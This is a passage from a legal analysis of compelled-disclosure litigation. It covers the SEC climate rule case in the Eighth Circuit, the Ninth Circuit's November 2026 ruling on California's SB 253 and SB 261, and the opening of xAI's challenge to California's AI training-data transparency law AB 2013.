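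When parties challenge the same rule in several circuits, a judicial panel picks one by lottery. On March 21 it chose the Eighth Circuit. The Fifth Circuit ended its stay the next day and transferred its case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Iowa v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. On April 4 the SEC suspended the rule until the courts finished reviewing it, and companies have never had to comply with it.

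The parties completed their briefs in September 2024. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November, and Republicans took control of the SEC in early 2025. On March 27, 2025, the commission voted to end its defense of the rule. Its staff told the court that the agency's lawyers could no longer make the arguments in their brief.

According to the State of Iowa's *Consolidated Motion to Lift Abeyance* (2026), the SEC also suggested in the letter that the judges set the rule aside under the APA and not reach the First Amendment claim.

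Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democrat left on the commission, dissented. An agency has to follow the same public process to repeal a rule as to adopt one, and Crenshaw accused the majority of trying to get rid of the rule without that process. She wrote that if the case went on, the court should appoint a lawyer to defend the rule in the SEC's place.

The District of Columbia and a group of states still defended the rule in court as intervenors, outsiders whom a court allows to take part as parties. They asked the Eighth Circuit to hold the case in abeyance, which suspends it without a decision. The court agreed on April 24, 2025, and ordered the SEC to say whether it would reconsider the rule, whether it would adhere to the rule if the challengers lost, and, if not, why it was not reconsidering the rule now.

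On July 23 the SEC replied that it did not intend to reconsider the rule at that time and wanted the court to decide the case. It declined to say what it would do if the court upheld the rule (Huber and Pierce, 2025, *SEC Responds to Eighth Circuit*). Crenshaw called the response "wholly unresponsive" on that point and said the commission plainly had no intention of letting the rule take effect.

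The SEC had a good tactical reason to want a judgment. As Harvard EELP's *Eighth Circuit Says SEC Must Defend or Revise Climate Risk Disclosure Rule* (2025) explains, a later commission could reverse a repeal by adopting a new rule, but a court decision that the SEC lacked authority would bind its successors. New administrations often repeal their predecessors' rules or ask a court to send them back for reconsideration, but an agency rarely refuses both to defend a rule and to repeal it.

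Huber and Pierce expected the court to decide the case, but on September 12, 2025, the judges refused. They kept the case in abeyance until the SEC either reconsidered the rule through notice-and-comment rulemaking, the public process for making or changing rules, or defended it again. The court wrote that it was the agency's "responsibility to determine" what would happen to the rule. *Eighth Circuit Tells SEC to Defend Climate Rules or Fix Them* (Ramonas, 2025) reported the order that evening.

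The SEC had suspended the rule until judicial review was complete, but the court's order put that review on hold until the SEC acted. The rule could therefore have stayed suspended indefinitely without anyone having found it unlawful.

On May 7, 2026, the SEC told the court that it had decided to reconsider the rule after all and had sent a draft repeal to the White House office that reviews regulations. The challengers moved the next day to lift the abeyance. They cited Airlines for America v. Department of Transportation (2026), in which the full Fifth Circuit unanimously held that a court must vacate a rule once the agency concedes that it broke the APA, and argued that the SEC had in substance made the same concession. The SEC consented to the motion.

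Only the intervening states opposed the motion. They argued that the SEC had not conceded a violation, that the court did not have to act "based on SEC's say-so", and that the delay did not harm the challengers because the rule was not in force. The two cases do differ on the first point, since the Transportation Department had admitted a specific error, failing to let the public comment on a study, while the SEC had spoken of "concerns". The Eighth Circuit denied the motion on May 21, 2026.

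### The proposed rescission

Eight days later the SEC proposed to rescind the entire rule, arguing mainly that it never had the authority to adopt it. Schedule A of the Securities Act lists 32 items that a company must disclose when it sells securities to the public, such as its business, capital and directors' pay. The SEC now says it can require "other information" only on subjects comparable to those on the list, which concern a company's business or financial characteristics.

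The SEC also argues that the rule would have regulated how companies are run under the guise of disclosure, because a company made to describe how it manages climate risk will feel pressure to manage it. States traditionally regulate corporate governance. For these reasons, and because climate policy is contentious and costly, the SEC now agrees with its former opponents that the major questions doctrine applies.

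The SEC adds that it would repeal the rule as bad policy even if it had the authority to adopt it. It considers existing disclosure duties sufficient and estimates that rescission would save companies about $4.9 billion a year over ten years. It does not cite the First Amendment as a ground for repeal.

Sara Dewey of Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program thinks the argument about authority reaches too far. In *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (2026), she points out that Schedule A has no direct equivalent of several established disclosure duties, including risk factors and management's discussion and analysis. If a court adopted the SEC's reading, challengers could use it against those duties too. The SEC could reply that those duties concern a company's business and finances, but so did much of the climate rule. The complaint about steering management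 also applies to Item 106, the 2023 cybersecurity rule, which covers one kind of risk and requires disclosure about board oversight.

Dewey also finds weaknesses in the SEC's policy reasons. The SEC admits that investors will find it harder to use climate information in valuing companies, but it doesn't quantify that loss. It gives little explanation of why information it called inconsistent in 2024 is adequate now. It also treats a partial repeal, such as keeping the duties only for the largest companies, as unreasonable because the parts of the rule depend on one another. An agency that changes its policy must give reasons and consider alternatives. Opponents of the rescission could cite the buyback ruling against the agency, since it shows what can happen when the SEC neglects evidence.

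The public comment period ended on August 3, 2026. Public pension managers urged the SEC to keep the rule because it would provide information they cannot always get elsewhere (Chemnick, 2026, *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*). Seventeen state financial officers wrote in support of the repeal (West Kentucky Star, August 10, *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*).

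The SEC had not announced a final rescission by early December 2026. Opponents generally cannot ask a court to review a rule until it is final, although Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reported that investor advocates were already questioning whether the change was legal. A final rescission would probably make the Eighth Circuit case moot. If another court then overturned the rescission, the 2024 rule would be reinstated and the old challenges could resume.

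### What later litigants can use

Iowa v. SEC can't be cited as authority on compelled speech. The SEC acknowledged in its 2026 proposal that the court "has not made any decision on the merits" of any challenger's arguments. The Fifth Circuit's brief stay and the Eighth Circuit's abeyance orders were procedural. Neither a company challenging an AI reporting law nor a state defending one can claim that a court decided whether climate disclosure is constitutional.

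When the SEC changed its position, it told the Eighth Circuit that it doubted its statutory authority and the balance of costs and benefits, but it made no admission about speech. Its doubts have almost no bearing on a state AI law, which needs no authorization from Congress.

The briefs are still useful because they apply the three tests to a rule that, like AI reporting laws, mixed measurements, descriptions of internal processes and forecasts. A developer reporting how many security incidents it had last year is comparable to a trucking company reporting its emissions, and a developer estimating the chance of losing control of a model is comparable to a company predicting the effects of a carbon tax. Lawyers on either side could adapt much of what the Chamber and the SEC wrote in 2024.

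Materiality is harder to adapt to AI safety reporting. It let the SEC say that a company had to disclose information only when its own investors would consider it important. A safety statute needs a different threshold, such as a danger of mass casualties, and a developer may dispute whether its model comes close to that threshold.

### Could an AI rule meet the same end?

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the largest AI models to report to it every quarter on their training runs and safety tests. The rule was not yet final when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on January 20, 2025. The proposal lost that basis without any company having to persuade a judge that the reports were compelled speech.

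A final rule would be harder to remove, but the climate case shows how an agency that opposes a rule can keep it from taking effect. The agency can suspend the rule while a lawsuit is pending, stop defending it, and delay a formal repeal. The SEC commissioners who adopted the climate rule suspended it themselves, although they wanted to keep it, and their successors only had to leave the suspension in place.

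Congress could make this harder by writing the duty into a statute, which an agency cannot repeal. The agency could still decline to enforce it, as SEC staff did with most of the conflict minerals rule in 2017. The duty would depend less on the agency if it took effect without an agency rule and someone else could enforce it.

State statutes such as California's SB 53 do not depend on a federal agency, but the state's own lawyers could refuse to defend one, and the results can be permanent. In 2008 California voters banned same-sex marriage through a ballot measure, Proposition 8. State officials declined to defend the measure in federal court, so its sponsors did, and they lost at trial. In Hollingsworth v. Perry (2013), the Supreme Court held that the sponsors had no right to appeal because the loss had not injured them personally, so the trial court's ruling against the measure stood.

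California's current leaders have shown no sign of abandoning SB 53, and the threat to the law is more likely to come from Washington. Dewey notes that the Trump administration issued an executive order in December 2025 aimed at overriding state AI disclosure and liability laws. That order is hard to reconcile with the SEC's climate proposal, which defends the states' authority over corporations against federal intrusion.

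Intervenors can partly protect a rule that its agency no longer supports. In the climate case, the states won the first abeyance and helped prevent a quick judgment against the rule. If the court had resumed the case, they could have defended the rule on the merits, including its constitutionality. They could not make the SEC lift its suspension of the rule, enforce it or keep it. Their remaining options are to comment on the rescission and to sue once it is final.

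Supporters of an AI rule would have to intervene early, before the agency changed its position, because courts are less likely to allow late intervention. They would also need an injury of their own in case they had to appeal alone. A state with a pension fund can argue that it invests in the companies concerned and needs the information to value them. A group worried about catastrophic AI risk would have more trouble, because it would have to show that losing access to the reports had harmed it concretely, and a general interest in public safety would not be enough.

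## California's climate reports: Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

While the SEC was still drafting its climate rule, California passed two climate reporting laws that went further and did not depend on a federal agency. The SEC's rule never took effect, but the first reports under one of the California laws were due on November 10, 2026. The day before they were due, a divided Ninth Circuit panel issued an opinion on whether climate disclosure duties violate the First Amendment, which no appeals court had done in the SEC case. The panel found some of California's requirements probably constitutional and others probably not.

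### What the two laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 253 and SB 261 on October 7, 2023. SB 253, the Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, applies to companies that do business in California and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue. They must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, starting with Scope 1 and 2 in 2026 and adding Scope 3 in 2027. They must follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used accounting standard, and have an outside firm check the figures, which then become public.

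For a privately owned supermarket chain with stores in California and Nevada, Scope 1 emissions include exhaust from its delivery trucks and refrigerant that leaks from its freezers. The chain can calculate these from fuel receipts and maintenance records, and its Scope 2 emissions from its electricity bills. Its Scope 3 emissions include methane from the cows that produce its milk, fuel burned by the factories that make its packaging, and much else that happens on other companies' property. To report those, the chain would have to question its suppliers or use industry averages, which the law allows.

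Few farms have $1 billion in revenue, but many sell to companies that do, and those companies would have asked the farms for data. This helps explain why the American Farm Bureau Federation joined the lawsuit.

SB 261, the Climate-Related Financial Risk Act, covers companies that do business in California and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Every two years, each company must publish a report on its website describing its climate-related financial risks and what it has done to reduce or adapt to them. The statute defines these as material risks of harm to financial outcomes from the physical effects of climate change or from the shift away from fossil fuels. Its examples include risks to supply chains, consumer demand, employee health, and "financial markets and economic health". A supermarket chain might have to consider whether drought will raise the price of lettuce, whether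 a future carbon tax will make its trucks more expensive to run, and whether shoppers will stop buying beef.

SB 261 prescribes the structure of the report. According to the law firm O'Melveny, a company could follow the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an international group of finance and business experts, or the international accounting standards that cover the same subject. The task force made eleven recommendations under four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One is that a company explain how well its strategy would hold up under different amounts of warming. A company that leaves something out must explain the gap and how it plans to fill it. The penalty for not complying is up to $50,000 a year, according to Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represents the challengers.

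California borrowed these ideas from investor disclosure and defends the laws partly as a service to investors, but they are not securities rules. They apply whether or not a company has sold shares to the public, and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which mainly deals with air pollution, carries them out. SB 253 has no materiality condition, so a company must report its emissions even if no investor would care about them. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

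### The injunction against SB 261

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and five other business groups sued in federal court in Los Angeles in January 2024, arguing that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened interstate commerce. The Chamber's *Amended Complaint* (2024) accused the legislature of trying to "create accountability" for companies that legislators thought were not doing enough about climate change. The Chamber was in effect calling the goal of informing investors a pretext, much as it did with the SEC's rule.

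Judge Otis Wright dismissed the other two claims in February 2025, leaving only the First Amendment claim. On August 13, 2025, he denied a preliminary injunction against either law. He found that both laws regulate commercial speech and reasonably advance California's interests in informing investors and reducing emissions, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit* (2026). He reviewed SB 253 under the lenient Zauderer test and SB 261 under intermediate scrutiny.

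The business groups appealed. Because the first SB 261 reports were due on January 1, 2026, they also asked for an injunction during the appeal, which Wright refused in September. In its motion, the Chamber argued that mere investor "curiosity" could not justify compelled speech, that no evidence showed the laws would do much to reduce emissions, and that California had not proved widespread corporate deception, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025). The argument about deception persuaded the appeals court, but the argument about investor curiosity did not as far as a company's own emissions were concerned.

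With the deadline seven weeks away, the groups took their request to the Supreme Court on November 10. They withdrew it after the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 on November 18, as Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025) reports. The Ninth Circuit left SB 253 in force. Its two-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*. The order left unclear whether the judges thought the challengers would win or simply considered a pause fairer while they decided.

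The injunction against enforcing SB 261 covered only members of the groups that had sued, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal*. In December CARB announced that it would not enforce the January deadline against other companies either. SB 253 went ahead, but the deadline for the first Scope 1 and 2 reports, which CARB had originally proposed for the summer of 2026, eventually became November 10. For that round, CARB agreed to accept whatever a company could work out from information it already had.

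### The November 2026 opinion

Judges Jacqueline Nguyen, Mark Bennett and Kiyo Matsumoto heard the appeal on January 9, 2026, and ruled ten months later. Nguyen wrote the majority opinion. Bennett concurred in the judgment in part and dissented in part, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). He therefore agreed with part of the result, but not necessarily with the majority's reasons for it. Nguyen's and Matsumoto's votes were enough to decide every issue.

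All three duties came before the court on an appeal from the denial of a preliminary injunction. The judges therefore decided whether the challengers were likely to succeed, and they did not declare any part of either law valid or invalid. They agreed with Wright about Scope 1 and 2 but reversed him on everything else:

| Duty | Trial court, August 2025 | Ninth Circuit, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
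| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial speech; probably valid under Zauderer | Commercial speech; probably valid under intermediate scrutiny |
| Scope 3 emissions | Commercial speech; probably valid under Zauderer | Noncommercial speech; probably invalid under strict scrutiny |
| SB 261 risk reports | Commercial speech; probably valid under intermediate scrutiny | Noncommercial speech; probably invalid under strict scrutiny |

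In each case, the duty survived if the court classed it as commercial speech and failed if it did not. The Chamber had anticipated this. According to the law firm Pillsbury, its lawyers said at oral argument that California's defense depended entirely on that classification. They argued that the classification was wrong because the reports were not advertisements, did not concern identified products and were not closely connected to any transaction.

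Another possible defense for California was that the laws regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally. Nguyen asked at the hearing whether the state was making that argument, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The panel still applied the usual speech tests.

### A company's own emissions

The majority tied Scope 1 and 2 reports to transactions in the markets where companies raise money. It held that the reporting duties require "factual information on emissions" from a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions". It wrote that the figures work "like product warnings in capital markets" because high emissions may point to a greater risk of poor returns.

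That is a broad definition of commercial speech. A supermarket chain that posts its emissions total is not offering to sell anything, and the chain in this example has no publicly traded shares. But it borrows from banks, and its owners may one day want to sell it. The Chamber argued that California should at least have limited the law to public companies, and the majority disagreed. In his opinion in the conflict minerals case, Judge Raymond Randolph had confined Zauderer to advertisements and product labels and had shown much less interest in what a corporate report might mean to investors.

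The majority also thought that Scope 1 and 2 reports were neutral. Companies did not have to "attribute culpability", "assign moral significance to [their] emissions", or endorse California's climate policy. A company reports its emissions in tons. Customers may think badly of the number, but the state does not make the company describe it with a judgmental phrase like "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

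After deciding that the speech was commercial, the judges applied intermediate scrutiny, which required California to provide evidence. They left open whether the more lenient Zauderer test was available. The court accepted two of the state's three interests as substantial: giving investors accurate information that they lack and companies have, and reducing greenhouse gas emissions.

On the second of these, the majority credited studies showing that companies cut their emissions by about 7 to 8 percent when they had to report Scope 1 and 2. Two published studies found reductions of about that size. Downar and colleagues (2021) examined a British rule that required listed companies to disclose their emissions in their annual reports from 2013. Companies subject to the rule cut emissions by about 8 percent compared with similar European companies, with no clear loss of profit margins. Tomar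 (2023) found a fall of 7.9 percent at American industrial sites after the federal government began publishing each site's emissions, apparently because managers could see how they compared with their competitors.

Both studies measured direct emissions at individual sites, so they are better evidence for Scope 1 than for Scope 2. Neither shows that every company covered by SB 253 would respond the same way, since a power plant has more emissions to cut than a bank does. But intermediate scrutiny does not require that proof, and California was in a far stronger position than the SEC was in the conflict minerals case, where the government had only a theory about how disclosure would reduce violence in the Congo.

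The state's third interest was preventing misleading speech. California argued that some companies gave consumers a false impression through green advertising and public climate pledges. According to Morrison Foerster, the court found that the record did not show that companies that talk about climate change routinely mislead people. It also found that some of the conduct California complained about, such as lobbying against climate legislation while using green branding, was not inherently misleading. A company can sincerely reduce its own emissions and still oppose a bill that would require others to do so.

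Losing this argument did not change the outcome for California, because the other two interests were enough. The loss would matter more in a court that limited Zauderer to correcting deception. It also suggests that a legislature cannot justify a reporting duty for a whole industry by pointing to a few companies with misleading advertisements.

The Chamber also proposed that California estimate companies' emissions itself. The majority rejected this alternative for Scope 1 and 2 emissions. An outsider's estimate of how much diesel a supermarket chain burns is plainly worse than a figure taken from the chain's own receipts.

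### Emissions from suppliers and customers

The same alternative argument succeeded against Scope 3. The majority held that a report about these emissions is "insufficiently tethered" to the company's own operations and to capital transactions, because the emissions come from "diffuse third-party conduct". The report was therefore not commercial speech, and California had to satisfy strict scrutiny.

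The court assumed that the state's interests were compelling and considered whether the duty was narrowly tailored to them. The supermarket chain does not know how much methane its suppliers' cows produce. It can ask the farms, many of which will not know either, or it can multiply gallons of milk by an industry average. The majority concluded that neither method was accurate enough to justify making companies publish the result when California had less burdensome options, such as encouraging voluntary reporting or producing its own estimates.

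An official estimate based on industry averages would be no more accurate than a company's. But under strict scrutiny, the government cannot compel speech if it can pursue its goal without doing so, and California could publish its own equally rough estimates. Under intermediate scrutiny, California could have argued that companies are better placed to collect the data, and it might well have won.

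The majority also thought the link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions was "too attenuated". The state had submitted no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, since the studies that the court credited concerned Scope 1 and 2.

The majority's skepticism about investors seems reasonable for a supermarket chain but less convincing for an oil refiner or a carmaker, whose Scope 3 emissions come mostly from customers burning fuel. If governments tax that fuel or drivers switch to electric cars, the company loses sales, and an investor who looked only at emissions from the refinery or factory would miss most of that risk. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol divides Scope 3 into fifteen categories, including business travel and employees' commutes. A legislature could require companies to report only the category that covers the use of their products, and could limit the requirement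 to companies whose products burn fuel. That law would more plausibly concern the company's own business.

The emphasis on third parties is also open to question. The D.C. Circuit upheld labels showing where cattle were born and raised, although the grocers who sell the beef have no part in raising the cattle. NAM, the trade group in the conflict minerals case, did not object to its members reporting what they learned about their suppliers' suppliers. The Ninth Circuit had firmer support in NIFLA, where the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to a notice about someone else's services.

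At the hearing, the Chamber had argued that SB 253 makes companies take responsibility for emissions that belong to others. That is a little unfair. The accounting standard counts the same methane in both the farm's Scope 1 and the supermarket's Scope 3 because more than one business may be able to reduce it. But a shopper who sees a supermarket's total may not know that, and Scope 3 will often be many times larger than the rest of the total.

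### Predictions and policy views

The majority found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional, a worse outcome than SB 253's. At oral argument, King & Spalding reported, Nguyen had worried that the law's language was vague and broad. She wrote in her opinion that the law compels noncommercial speech because it makes companies disclose "subjective ideological assessments". In practice, she thought, a company had to answer "a speculative and contested policy question" about climate change.

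Morrison Foerster's account of the opinion separates two kinds of judgment that SB 261 requires. A company must predict uncertain events, such as new legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and it must take a view on how climate change should influence its business model and planning. The supermarket chain would be making a prediction if it wrote that California will probably tax diesel within ten years. It would be taking a view on policy if it explained why it thinks it should or should not buy electric trucks as a result. The court contrasted both with a record of past emissions and objected that companies had to express these judgments within a framework the state prescribed.

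The prediction is closer to ordinary business information than the majority's language suggests. A fleet manager who expects a diesel tax is estimating the future cost of running trucks, and "ideological" seems the wrong word for that. The word fits the second judgment better, especially for a company whose owners believe that climate change is none of its business. The company could say so, but it would have to do that on its own website every two years, under headings that assume climate change is its business.

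Under strict scrutiny, California's other options counted against SB 261. The state could have informed investors by offering incentives for voluntary disclosure, and it could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly. It had also failed to show that SB 261 would reduce emissions at all. Almost any compulsory report could fail strict scrutiny because a legislature can nearly always pay for voluntary disclosure instead. The companies with the worst risks have the least reason to accept such an offer, but that does little to help a state defend its mandate.

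### Two earlier Ninth Circuit cases

The majority contrasted Scope 1 and 2 reports with the laws subject to strict scrutiny in recent cases. The Ninth Circuit decided two of the best-known cases in 2024, both about California laws that required internet companies to write reports.

X Corp. v. Bonta concerned AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, the reports had to cover how a company's terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how much content it had flagged in each category. X, formerly Twitter, argued that this forced it to take positions on political questions. The trial court applied Zauderer and refused an injunction. In a decision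 that Bennett joined, the Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the disputed parts of the law compelled noncommercial speech and probably failed strict scrutiny.

The court accepted in X Corp. that a state might require a company to disclose its existing policies. It thought AB 587 went further by making each company describe those policies in the state's categories, and so reveal its views on, for example, the boundary between misinformation and opinion. SB 261 is similar in that both laws supplied a list of contested subjects and made every company address it. Scope 1 and 2 reports do not require a company to give an opinion.

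A commentary on X Corp. published by AEI, a conservative think tank, welcomed the result and noted that Justice Clarence Thomas wants the Supreme Court to reconsider Zauderer. If the Court did so, the Ninth Circuit's treatment of Scope 1 and 2 would be safer than the trial court's, because the Ninth Circuit did not rely on Zauderer.

The law challenged in NetChoice v. Bonta required something even closer to a risk report. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act made online businesses assess and report whether features that children were likely to use could expose them to harmful content, and write a plan to reduce the danger. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued. The Ninth Circuit held that the duty compelled businesses to give opinions about harm to children, that the reports were not commercial speech, and that the duty probably failed strict scrutiny. It left in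 place an injunction against that part of the law.

NetChoice is a difficult precedent for any state that wants companies to evaluate themselves, for two reasons. First, the court held that the First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential and businesses had to give them only to the state attorney general on request. Second, businesses had to address the risks they found, which the court thought would make them censor lawful content on the state's behalf. SB 261 has less of the second problem because it requires a company to describe any measures it has taken, but does not require it to take any or to remove anything other people have said.

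The majority therefore extended the approach of the 2024 cases beyond the internet. X Corp. and NetChoice both concerned laws that required companies to explain how they judged what their users posted, and courts have reason to be especially careful with such laws. A supermarket's forecast of lettuce prices involves nobody else's expression, so the ruling on SB 261 shows that the Ninth Circuit's concern about compelled opinions is not limited to content moderation, which matters for California's AI law, SB 53.

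### Forecasts that investors already read

The SB 261 ruling is hard to reconcile with the same opinion's reasoning on emissions. The court treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because high emissions may be a sign of poor returns for investors. A report under SB 261 would have discussed those returns directly. A bank deciding whether to finance the supermarket chain's new warehouse would learn more from an honest account of the flood risk there than from last year's diesel emissions.

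Investors have also read forecasts like these for decades in filings under Items 105 and 303, which the SEC's 2010 guidance applied to climate change. Many of the public companies covered by SB 261 already publish some of the information it requires. *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument in Challenge to California Climate Disclosure Laws* (Slack, 2026) reports that California argued at the hearing that its laws would help investors and make companies' voluntary disclosures somewhat more uniform. Insurers and coal producers discuss climate change in their annual reports because it affects their profits, so it is difficult to call the subject ideological.

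The majority's reasoning is also open to a doctrinal objection. Courts have usually used the distinction between fact and opinion to decide whether Zauderer applies, not whether speech is commercial in the first place. A car dealer's promise of ten years of trouble-free driving is a prediction, but it is still an advertisement. The majority treated SB 261 reports as noncommercial speech because they were subjective. It therefore applied strict scrutiny to the law instead of intermediate scrutiny, which the trial judge thought the law would survive.

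The first of the Chamber's two answers is that the comparison with securities filings fails because those filings accompany securities that somebody can buy. Gibson Dunn pointed out that SB 261 applies even to companies that have never spoken publicly about climate change or sold products in California. In its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025), the Chamber made a related argument that the SB 253 disclosures did not concern any product or service on offer.

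This answer is persuasive for a private supermarket chain but not for a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, whose shares are for sale every weekday. It also conflicts with the majority's treatment of the private chain's Scope 1 report, which the court considered commercial speech even though it doesn't accompany securities either.

The other answer concerns what the state makes a company say. Gibson Dunn described SB 261 reports as pages of narrative, speculative analysis and policy views on climate change. Under Item 105, a company decides which risks are worth mentioning and can leave out climate change if it thinks the subject isn't. SB 261 prescribes the subject, so a company that considers climate change irrelevant still has to publish a report explaining why. The SEC's climate rule fell in between because it also prescribed the subject but let a company with no material climate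 risk omit most of the items.

This second answer is better, and it fits the point in Central Hudson that sellers can check what they say about their own products. The supermarket chain can check its fuel receipts, but it has no special knowledge of what the California legislature will do about diesel in 2036.

That reasoning would support a narrower decision than the majority's. Some of the disclosures SB 261 requires are factual, such as whether the board discusses climate risk, who is responsible for it and what the company has already done. A court could have treated those items like Scope 1 emissions and blocked only the forecasts and the discussion of strategy. The majority instead found the law likely unconstitutional "in its entirety", in WilmerHale's words, which suggests that when a statute requires facts and opinions under one heading, courts may block both.

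### What happens next

The first open question is whether the rest of SB 253 can operate without the Scope 3 requirement. The Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Judge Wright to decide whether that requirement is severable in this sense. If it is not, WilmerHale warns, a court could block the whole law, including the Scope 1 and 2 duties that the Ninth Circuit found likely constitutional.

California courts consider three things when deciding whether to sever part of a statute: whether the remaining text makes sense grammatically, whether it works on its own, and whether the legislature would have passed it without the invalid part. California has a good case on the first two. Scope 3 reporting was due to start a year after the rest, so the law was already meant to operate without it at first, and a company can add up its own fuel use without information from its suppliers. The third is more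 debatable. Scope 3 is by far the largest part of many companies' total emissions, and the Chamber could argue that legislators wanted complete reporting or none. But a legislature concerned about emissions would presumably have preferred partial reporting to none.

Either side could also ask the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The petition was due within 14 days of the judgment, around November 23, unless the court allowed more time. News outlets had not reported one by the end of the month. The split panel makes rehearing somewhat more likely, since at least one judge has already objected in writing. The losing side on any of the three duties could also ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

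If the opinion stands, the trial court will still have to reach a final judgment. In the Ninth Circuit, an appeals panel's conclusions on pure questions of law generally bind the trial judge for the rest of the case, even when the appeal is about a preliminary injunction. The panel's assessment of an incomplete record does not bind the judge, so California could bring new evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions, and the Chamber could challenge the studies behind the 7 to 8 percent estimate. But Wright would have much less freedom to decide that SB 261 regulates commercial speech after all.

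Morrison Foerster thinks the legislature may try again in 2027. Judging by the opinion, a duty to report past losses from storms and fires, or money already spent on flood defenses, would look much more like Scope 1 than like SB 261. Limiting a risk report to companies that sell securities to Californians would address the Chamber's point about transactions, though perhaps not the majority's point about opinions.

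That second change could create a problem under the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, in which Congress limited the states' power to regulate securities that trade on national exchanges. ExxonMobil argues that SB 261 conflicts with that act in a suit it filed against both California statutes in October 2025, in the federal court in Sacramento. Like the Chamber, ExxonMobil also makes a First Amendment claim. It objects to using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which it says singles out large companies for blame however efficiently they operate, and to having to speculate on its own website about a future it cannot know.

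California can reply that SB 261 does not control what any company files with the SEC. But to win under the First Amendment, the state has to stress that a climate risk report helps people decide whether to invest. The more convincing that argument is, the more the report looks like the kind of securities disclosure that Exxon says Congress reserved for the federal government.

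## AI training data summaries: xAI v. Bonta

On November 18, 2026, nine days after ruling on California's climate laws, the Ninth Circuit heard arguments in xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI (now SpaceXAI) makes the chatbot Grok. *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance* (Swift, 2026) calls the case the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court.

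### What developers have to publish

Governor Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, and the first training data summaries were due on January 1, 2026. The law covers anyone who builds a generative AI system and makes it available to Californians, or who substantially modifies an existing one. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no size threshold, so a two-person startup that retrains an existing model and releases the result has the same duty as OpenAI. The law applies to free systems and to releases since the start of 2022. It exempts certain security, aircraft and defense systems.

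A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website, addressing at least twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which the developer may give as a range), and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified the data. The summary must also address copyrighted material, personal information and synthetic data, which a computer generates for use in training. The statute does not specify how detailed the summary must be.

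OpenAI's summary is very general. According to Popular AI, OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources: public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI adds that it began collecting data around 2018. An illustrator could not learn from this summary whether OpenAI trained a model on a particular drawing. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also posted a summary, and finds both companies' disclosures high-level, OpenAI's particularly so. xAI has posted one too, listing public internet data and third-party material among its sources.

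AB 2013 sets no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. When Sokhansanj wrote in January 2026, the attorney general had not issued guidance on how much detail the law requires.

### xAI's objection

xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the deadline. It argues that California is compelling it to speak about how it builds Grok, and that the law must therefore pass strict scrutiny. It also claims that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation and is unconstitutionally vague.

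xAI makes its free speech argument at length in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed in March to support drug makers in a related Supreme Court case. The company argues that the right to stay silent covers facts as well as opinions, and that neither of the easier tests, Zauderer and Central Hudson, applies. In its view, commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction, which a list of datasets does not do. It also argues that Zauderer review applies only when a company is already advertising and the disclosure keeps the advertisement from misleading people, and that the Supreme Court wrote the Central Hudson test for laws that restrict speech, not laws that compel it.

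xAI warns that otherwise a state could demand anything that might interest a buyer. It could make Hermès explain how it decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or make a carmaker reveal that it considers a competitor's SUV better than its own. The SUV example is less worrying than it sounds, because the Ninth Circuit has since given strong protection against compelled opinions in its climate ruling. The Birkin example is harder to answer, since a company's method of choosing customers is a fact about its own business.

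### The order of March 4, 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California denied xAI a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces most of his First Amendment reasoning.

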